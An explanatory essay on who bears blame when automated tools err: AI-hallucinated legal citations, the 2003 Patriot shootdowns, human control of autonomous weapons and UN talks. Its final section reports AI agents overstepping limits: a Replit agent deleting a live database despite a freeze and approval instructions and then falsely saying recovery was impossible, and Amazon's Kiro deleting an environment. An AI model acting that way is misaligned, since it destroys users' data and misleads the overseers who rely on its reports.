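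Schwartz testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. That was perhaps an understandable mistake in early 2023, but it was no excuse once he had looked for *Varghese* and found nothing, because he then had evidence of an error and no longer had to predict one.

### Later cases and penalties

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, analysed the October version, which had 1,492 American cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. Many of the decisions contain only a warning. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. When lawyers had to pay money, the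 median amount was $3,000.

The largest penalty came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) counts 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations across three briefs. The ABA Journal reports that a federal judge in Oregon ordered two lawyers to pay $110,000 in fines and legal fees, and called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". Deleting the fake cases had not helped, because the legal claims that rested on them stayed in the brief, and the court called this a cover-up.

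Georgia's supreme court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months over filings in a murder case that contained 21 AI-generated citations she had not checked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs*. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations, and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

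Courts have treated some lawyers more leniently. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* reports that the Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $10,000 when it could have fined him $16,500, noting his serious health problems. Two federal appeals courts have said that lawyers they punished might have received lighter penalties if they had been open about their mistakes sooner. These reasons all concern the lawyer's time, health or honesty, not how predictable the tool was.

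### Why courts need not ask how consistent the tool was

Suppose each citation that an AI tool supplies has an independent 2 percent chance of being false. The chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The lawyer cannot tell whether her brief contains a false citation, or which citation to suspect. But if each citation takes three minutes to look up, she can check all 20 in an hour. Checking only five would leave a 26 percent chance of a false citation among the other 15.

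A lawyer can check every case an AI tool cites and still save time, because looking up a case takes much less time than finding a suitable one. The radiologist whose AI reader missed tumours at random could catch the errors only by re-reading every scan. The lawyer can also check before the brief has any effect, while a driver may have only seconds to react. She can therefore fairly be blamed for citing an invented case if she knew that the tool sometimes makes cases up, even if she didn't know which ones were invented.

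Whether the tool would give the same false citation again makes little difference, because looking up the case catches the error either way. Asking the tool to check itself is a poor substitute. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the reply that the case existed and was available on Westlaw, a standard legal database.

False citations tend to cluster in the same briefs. *Nebraska Supreme Court Suspends Omaha Lawyer Over AI Divorce Brief* (Jimenez, 2026) reports that 57 of the 63 citations in one lawyer's brief were defective, and 20 of the cases were hallucinated. For a given error rate, clustering means that fewer briefs contain false citations, but those that do contain more of them. Even a quick spot check would have exposed the problems in this brief, which makes the lawyer's failure harder to excuse.

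The same court went further on 4 December 2026, in a criminal appeal whose brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer could not explain them and denied that AI had written that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court removed the citations and referred her for possible discipline without determining their source. Lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, so the court did not need to know how any tool behaved. The Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) charged a lawyer $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation, so the penalty depended only on what the lawyer filed.

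The case for checking citations could weaken as tools improve. If only one citation in 1,000 were false, about one brief in 50 would contain a false citation, and lawyers would spend 50 hours on lookups for each bad brief they caught. That may still be worthwhile, since a fake case wastes the court's and the other side's time and can harm the client. Software can also do much of the checking. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker that handles three documents a month for free, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

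### Real cases that do not support the argument

Looking up a citation shows that the case exists, but not that the tool has described it correctly. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested how often legal research tools get the law wrong. These tools search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, put 202 questions to each tool in spring 2024. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. Most were general research questions or had answers that depended on the place or date. The rest asked for simple facts or contained a false assumption.

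The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

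All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mostly because it fully answered so few questions. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

The companies had promised much more. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The LexisNexis claim is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion cases that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it cited was real, and LexisNexis's own system marked it as still valid, so a lawyer who only looked up the case would have found nothing wrong. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule to the Supreme Court that was the opposite of what the court had held.

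The lawyer has to read the cases to catch such errors. If each case takes half an hour, checking a 20-citation brief takes ten hours instead of one. Magesh and colleagues conclude that lawyers must either verify every claim by hand, and lose much of the time the tool saves, or neglect their duties. The lawyer's situation is therefore closer to that of the radiologist who would have to re-read every scan. It is still fair to blame the lawyer if a cited decision plainly contradicts her brief, since lawyers are supposed to read the cases they rely on, but it is less fair if only a specialist would have noticed the mistake.

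Rule 11 makes a similar distinction. Castel notes that courts cannot punish a lawyer under the rule for a merely incorrect legal statement. Courts do punish lawyers for made-up quotations from real cases. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered the lawyers to pay $8,044 towards the other side's legal fees but let them file a new brief. A text search can expose a made-up quotation in seconds, so the argument for looking up citations also applies to quotations.

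### Whether newer tools do better

The Stanford figures cannot be applied to today's products, which have changed since 2024. They may also overstate the errors in everyday work, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions.

Charlotin's database gives some indirect evidence of improvement. It recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, but some of it may come from lawyers checking more. Nobody knows how many filings use AI, so these counts cannot provide an error rate. The database probably misses many errors of interpretation, because a judge can spot a fake case more easily than a misread one.

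In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, Westlaw's specialised AI tool. The federal appeals court warned that the danger of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

### People without lawyers

Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves, but it requires only an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances". Someone without legal training can look up a citation on a free website as easily as a lawyer can, if she knows to do so. But she cannot be expected to notice that a later court has overruled the case or that the AI tool has reversed what the case means.

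A litigant with no legal training may not even realise that she is using a language model. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Guardian, describes a senior English prosecutor who cited an imaginary case that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search. If a prosecutor can make this mistake, the same mistake by an untrained litigant is only weak evidence of carelessness. A court can strike out her false citations and warn her, which protects the other side without treating her as a negligent professional. If she does it again after the warning, blame is much easier to justify.

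### Junior staff and deadlines

Checking citations is easy only for someone who has the time to do it. Suppose a partner hands a junior lawyer a brief with 20 citations 15 minutes before the deadline, and she can look up only five of them. If one of the others is false, most of the blame belongs to the partner, who left her so little time, unless she had a realistic chance to get the deadline extended and didn't mention that she couldn't check them all.

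Castel discusses an earlier case in which a court spared a junior lawyer whose complaint contained a false claim. The lawyer had relied on the client's signed statement and the firm's files, and had no reason to doubt them. LoDuca also trusted a colleague, but he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law, and he ignored the other side's warning. Rule 11 normally makes the firm jointly responsible, which discourages it from letting a junior employee take the blame. Some lawyers still blame junior staff. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern for fake citations was suspended for a year and a day, and had to serve 90 days of it.

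Signing somebody else's work is a weaker excuse for a lawyer who had time to read it. In *Out-Of-State Counsel's Fake Citations Cost Oregon Atty $14K*, Keckley (2026) reports that a judge sanctioned a lawyer who had missed fake citations in a colleague's motion, because he "failed to meaningfully participate in the case".

### Vendors that promise no false citations

A vendor's promise gives a lawyer some reason to trust its tool, much as the name "Autopilot" may reassure a driver. The promise does not excuse her for skipping an hour of lookups, because she can easily test it herself. It is a better excuse when the tool misreads a case, because that error takes far longer to detect and a phrase like "hallucination-free" seems to rule it out. The vendor then shares the blame, although a court enforcing Rule 11 will normally punish only the people responsible for the filing.

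Lawyers also depend on vendors to learn where a tool is weak. American bar associations tell their members to understand the risks of the AI they use, but Magesh and colleagues found that no legal AI company had published the specific information lawyers need to do this. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times and granted it only after they had released their first results. The researchers found slightly more hallucinations on questions that depended on the place or date. If vendors published hallucination rates by type of question for their current products, lawyers would know which answers to check by reading the whole case, and it would be fairer to blame them if they didn't.

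## Weapons and the demand for meaningful human control

The crew of an air-defence battery may have one minute to decide whether to fire, while a lawyer can spend an hour checking citations before anybody is harmed. Either choice can kill, because the object on the crew's radar may be a missile aimed at them or an aircraft from their own side. The American Patriot system tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and shoots them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

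### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence (2004) explains in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* that Patriot classified objects partly by their flight profile. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar equipment, were very broad because they covered the many types that exist worldwide. The descending Tornado's path matched those criteria, so the system mistook the aircraft for a missile.

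The crew's radar displayed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no response. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules allowed them to shoot in self-defence, and they did.

Nearly everything that could have corrected the symbol was missing. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If they had waited, the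 system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had trained them little on false alarms.

On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to study what had gone wrong. He explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

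After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it could not fire. Then the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a launcher in automatic mode would fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, which carries its own seeker, found no ballistic missile where it had been sent and hit White's aircraft instead.

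The official summary differs. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and that each unit's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If interference caused the false tracks, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence, because the same interference could have misled both. If Hawley is right about the order, the director also failed to predict how the system would respond to his own command.

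### Blame after the shootdowns

American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the military did not charge or discipline anyone, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The American announcement attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty IFF. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules for opening fire and the crew's training. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

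In White's case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted and called the recommendation an obvious example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation also found violations of standard launch procedures, but that the published summary gave no details. In December 2004 a military spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

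An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so the director had some control. To use it, he would have had to realise before the missile hit that a track reported by several posts was false. That is a lot to expect of someone whose training emphasised what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills".

The Army had been in a much better position to foresee the problem. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is easier to confuse one object with another. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the dangers.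 One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in 2003.

The failure of IFF was no surprise either. Defense Science Board (2005), a summary report by a committee that advises the Pentagon, notes that the encrypted version had performed poorly in many training exercises. As at Three Mile Island, the organisation had a warning that had not reached the operators.

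The Board's figures also show how a weapon can have an excellent record and still be dangerous to trust. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot shot down two of them, or about 0.005 percent. It engaged nine real missiles over the same period, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. A crew that sees a hostile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong, and this depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are flying. If the system had misclassified only one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have displayed 41 friendly aircraft as missiles along with the nine real ones, and about four in five hostile symbols would have been false. A crew with a minute to decide could not have estimated this rate, though planners could have done so before the war.

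Hawley says that specialists like him are very good at predicting the kinds of error that automation will cause, but very poor at predicting when and how often they will happen. The Patriot failures were predictable in that general way. That was enough for the Army to improve the training, narrow the criteria or restrict the automatic mode, but not enough for a crew to know that a particular symbol was a Tornado.

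After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but made Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which usually arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had barely lengthened training, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

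*Machine Failing* (2024) counts the Patriot shootdowns among several accidents caused partly by flaws in how military software was bought and developed. Another was the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

Friendly fire remains a problem for air defences. Toropin (2026) notes in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026.

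### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly answer

The Patriot batteries were automated, but people had set their criteria and could still intervene. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers weapons that choose their own targets and learn from experience. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be committing a war crime and could be tried for it. Sparrow asks who could fairly be held responsible when the machine does it.

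Sparrow considers three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people. The programmers may have warned the military of this risk, in which case the military accepted it. Blaming them would also be unfair because the machine was designed to make choices they could not predict. The commander ordered the mission, but the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less her orders determine what it does, and the less fair it is to blame her. The machine cannot be punished, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, since we owe at least that much to the people we kill. He therefore concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

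This resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, but Sparrow draws the stronger conclusion that such a gap makes a weapon impermissible, even if the weapon would make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

One reply is that a commander who knowingly uses a risky weapon accepts responsibility for what it does. Armies already treat artillery this way, although shells sometimes miss. Sparrow rejects this comparison for weapons that really make their own choices, but the reply still seems good for any weapon whose errors somebody has measured. A gunner knows roughly how far shells scatter and can keep them away from a village. If a commander knows equally well when an autonomous weapon goes wrong, she can also keep it away from the people it would endanger, and it is fair to blame her if she doesn't. On this view, the weapon's unpredictability, rather than its autonomy, excuses the commander.

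Marcus Schulzke replied in 2013 that armies already distribute responsibility along the chain of command. Senior officers and civilian leaders decide which weapons to use and under what rules, so they can share the blame for what follows. The Patriot cases support him in principle, because the most serious mistakes concerned training, software criteria and the choice of mode. Investigators could trace the Tornado's loss to such decisions, but the American military disciplined nobody for it. This shows a practical weakness in his reply, since when enough people share the blame, each may bear too little for anyone to act on.

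Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) reject Sparrow's premise instead. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, they compare autonomous weapons to other engineered products, for which regulators decide how much risk to tolerate. A death within that tolerance may be nobody's fault. They judge a weapon morally by whether it distributes the risks of war fairly, and argue that some autonomous weapons could do so. British law takes a similar approach to self-driving cars. But people on British roads also benefit from safer cars, and their own government sets the standard. Civilians in a war zone have no say in how much risk an enemy army tolerates, so they need more protection than the army's assurance that its tolerance is reasonable.

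### What makes human control meaningful

For about 20 years before Hawley wrote, American missile defences had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. He says decision makers considered this requirement met by little more than "a warm body" at the control station. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013 to demand more than a warm body. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out its main elements in a 2016 briefing paper for the organisation. They ask for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and for a user with accurate information about the technology, the situation and the result she wants. She must be able to judge and intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable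 afterwards. The battery that shot down the Tornado met few of these conditions:

| Roff and Moyes's condition | The Tornado's case |
|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Very broad criteria for a hostile missile, and an IFF system known to fail |
| Accurate information | A wrong symbol on the radar and a poor picture of the airspace |
| Time to judge and intervene | About one minute |
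| Accountability | British and American investigations, but no charges or discipline |

After an accident, an investigator asks whether the operator could have foreseen what the weapon did. Roff and Moyes make predictability a condition of control, so they want somebody to check that she can foresee what the weapon will do before giving it to her, and to withhold it if she can't. Article 36 (2025) still lists predictability and reliability among the core elements of meaningful control, along with traceability and explainability. The list sets no minimum level of predictability, so a government could endorse all of it and still approve nearly any weapon.

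The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the idea more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, under which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. Their version for machines has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise her own responsibility for its effects.

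Patriot failed the tracking condition when it classified the Tornado. The people using it had an overriding reason not to shoot at their own side, but the system responded to a flight profile and a missing signal, which were poor indicators of whose aircraft it was. Having a person press the button did not fix this, because the crew had little information beyond the system's output. On this account, a weapon that nobody supervises from moment to moment could in principle be under better human control than one whose operator approves every shot.

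The tracing condition also seems to fail, because it requires the same person to have both the necessary knowledge and the position to act on it. The crew had authority to fire but did not understand how easily the system could confuse a friendly aircraft with a missile. Hawley understood the general problem well but had no power to change how the Army used Patriot. The commanders had that power, but according to Hawley they trusted the system naively.

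Both conditions can be abused. A company could satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming a "responsible officer" and sending her on a short course, which would put her in a moral crumple zone unless she understood the system and could refuse to use it. The tracking condition depends on whose reasons count, and the people who design, order and use a weapon may disagree. Tracking also comes in degrees. A system may respond to the right reasons in nearly every situation its makers tested but fail in one they never imagined.

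### Twenty seconds to approve a target

People can also lose meaningful control when the machine only makes suggestions. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that six Israeli intelligence officers said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers still had to approve each target. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each and approved dozens a day. According to the report, the main check was whether the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

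The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one, and that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. The two accounts differ on how much the officers checked and what they knew about the errors, which are the facts that matter most here.

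Suppose the officers' account is right, and that an officer approves 30 people in a day, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being wrongly marked. The chance that at least one of them is an error is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

The officer can be almost certain that the day's list contains a mistake, but he can seldom tell in 20 seconds which name is wrong. Checking that the target is a man catches an error only if the system has marked a woman. The formula for an operator's share would put the officer's contribution to the choice of targets at almost nothing, but a low share doesn't excuse him for approving them.

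The officer is like a lawyer who knows that some of her citations are probably false, but the consequences are far worse and he has no quick way to check. The laws of war require those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A Patriot crew can't do much to verify a target in a minute, when a missile appears to be coming at them. But many of the strikes in Abraham's report hit people in their homes, and such an attack rarely has to be approved within 20 seconds. If the officers had so little time, it was because somebody above them wanted a certain number of targets. Whoever set that pace while knowing the error rate would deserve most of the blame. An officer who also knew the error rate would share some of the blame for continuing to approve names, although stopping might have meant disobeying an order.

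### Steady in tests, uncertain in battle

"Predictable" has at least two meanings in these debates, and a weapon can be predictable in one sense but not in the other. Arthur Holland Michel distinguishes them in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. A system is technically predictable if it performs as consistently in use as it did in testing. It is predictable in the second sense if people can anticipate its particular actions and the effects of using it in a given place, which depend on what it encounters there as well as on how it works.

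Suppose a drone circles over an area and attacks any enemy radar vehicle it recognises. In tests it recognised such vehicles 99 percent of the time and never attacked anything else. In battle, it strikes a radar vehicle as an ambulance is driving past, and people in the ambulance die. The drone behaved as the tests had led its operator to expect, but the operator could not have foreseen those deaths.

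She could have foreseen the risk, however, and reduced it. Suppose ambulances pass the vehicle at random, on average once every ten hours, and that the drone strikes if it finds the vehicle while one is nearby. The chance that at least one passes in t hours is

1 − e^(−t/10)

The operator has about a 5 percent chance of exposing an ambulance if she lets the drone search for half an hour, and about a 45 percent chance if she lets it search for six hours, although the machine and its test results are the same. The predictability of the weapon's effects therefore depends partly on the limits that people set on its time, area and targets. An operator can reasonably be blamed for setting limits that are too loose, provided she chose them herself and knew what was likely to be in the area.

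Article 36 (2024) traces the legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons to the fact that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific targets or exactly when and where the weapon will apply force. A sensible test for blame is whether the operator could foresee the kinds of harm that were likely within the limits she set. If blame required her to foresee the exact target, time and place, hardly anybody who used such a weapon would ever be to blame.

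### American policy and the Red Cross

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its main policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and revised in 2023), requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have argued that judgement is different from manual control. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to use a weapon, without approving every shot.

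The directive also sets requirements related to predictability. Weapons must go through realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, and work as anticipated in those conditions. They must complete an engagement within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or prompt for further instructions. The military must train operators and give them controls they can understand. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use, although the Pentagon can waive this in urgent cases.

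A flexible standard helps in missile defence. Hawley, though critical of Patriot, thinks that a mass missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to approve each response, and that high levels of automation are clearly necessary then. Requiring a person to approve every shot could lead to deaths. But the word "appropriate" gives an operator little protection if her superiors decide that one minute and a radar symbol are appropriate. The same military writes the policy, judges whether a weapon meets it and investigates afterwards. Hawley's experience with "positive human control" gives some reason to worry about how a similarly open phrase will work in practice.

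The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding international rules on autonomous weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It believes these would risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, in all but a few realistic situations. Under these rules, Sparrow's imaginary aircraft would be illegal, and no court would have to find somebody to blame for what it did.

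The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only those objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank's status is much less likely to change. The proposal would therefore make effects easier to foresee without any improvement in the technology. However, it would also stop armies from using autonomous weapons against some lawful targets, and it could not have saved White, because his aircraft was military by nature.

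The American and Red Cross positions overlap more than they appear to in public debate, since both call for realistic testing and for limits that match what people intend. They differ mainly over what happens when a weapon falls short. The directive lets American officials decide what to do, whereas the ICRC's proposal would make using the weapon illegal, so a state could not leave the risk to the operator's judgement.

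### The UN text on predictability

Governments have discussed such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on a "rolling text" of elements for a possible agreement. The group called the weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

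The passages on predictability changed repeatedly. Under an earlier version, states were to make the effects of these weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected that this wording had disappeared (*Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2026). The ICRC's paper shows that a similar requirement was back in the draft report of July 2026. That draft also required testing in realistic and variable environments, and adequately predictable and reliable functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets. On 4 September, the last day of negotiations, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still asking states to keep the provisions on predictability.

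The group adopted its report that day. In den Bosch summarised it the following week at a preparatory meeting, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records in an automatic transcript. He said the risk-reduction measures rested on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions and sometimes fundamental changes at the last minute.

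In den Bosch's description is close to the operational meaning of predictability, because it refers to effects in particular circumstances and not just to performance in tests. The December 2025 version of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* likewise tied its limits on effects to "the circumstances of their use". But a requirement that people understand a weapon's anticipated effects is weaker than a requirement that the weapon be predictable, because an operator might understand that nobody knows what her weapon will do.

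The wording on control also became weaker. The December version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch asked in September for "human" to apply to both nouns, but delegations later referred to "control and human judgment", which does not specify who or what exercises the control. According to a United Nations meeting transcript, Turkey said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control.

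The text that states discussed in March 2026 included the principle that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026). The campaign, a coalition of organisations, welcomed the principle but added that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control. Almost nobody wants to blame the weapon, and the principle does not settle which person should be held accountable. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that the chair had also replaced "user" with "operator" in the description of these weapons. If states insist that a human must always answer but drop the requirements on predictability, the operator is the easiest person to hold responsible.

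### The November 2026 review conference

By early September, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The treaty's review conference in Geneva in November had to decide whether to negotiate. During the conference, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control.

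Supporters of a treaty argue that the laws of war leave a gap when a machine selects the target, because those laws place duties on people and states. In March, Reuters reported that the United States and Russia, among others, thought existing law was enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and that these weapons could help armies comply with the law. They might, since a machine does not shoot out of fear or revenge. But a soldier who is responsible for the weapon under existing law still needs to be able to foresee what it will do, and that law does not specify how much evidence her government must give her.

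Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. An overwhelming majority supported a mandate for a binding treaty, but an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the United States also opposed such a mandate.

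On 21 November the conference instead gave states two more years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The mandate keeps the work going in a forum that includes the major military powers. But because it requires consensus, any one of the 128 parties can block a rule on predictability or have it removed from the text, as a few delegations apparently did with other provisions in September. In the meantime, each military decides for itself how well a soldier must be able to predict a weapon's behavior before she is held responsible for what it does.

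## Software agents that behave differently from run to run

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a job itself, for example by running commands, editing files or changing a database. Its operator usually sets the task and leaves it to work. The same agent can succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next even if nobody has changed anything, so an operator who has watched it succeed may know less about the next run than she thinks.

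### Three deletions

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that it still deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

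Lemkin's instructions were very clear, but instructions only influence what a language model does. Denying an agent permission to delete a database prevents it from doing so. Replit was well placed to restrict the agent's permissions, and it accepted the blame.

The Financial Times reports that a system Amazon's customers use to track their cloud spending went down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to it. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It added that the outage affected one service in one region and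 that no customer had asked about it.

Amazon's explanation is partly convincing. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, and Amazon says the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". But if the permissions were too broad, whoever set them is also at fault. Employees also told the Financial Times that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that its procedures were at fault, not just one engineer. Amazon came close to saying this in a later statement about other outages: "our systems allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact".

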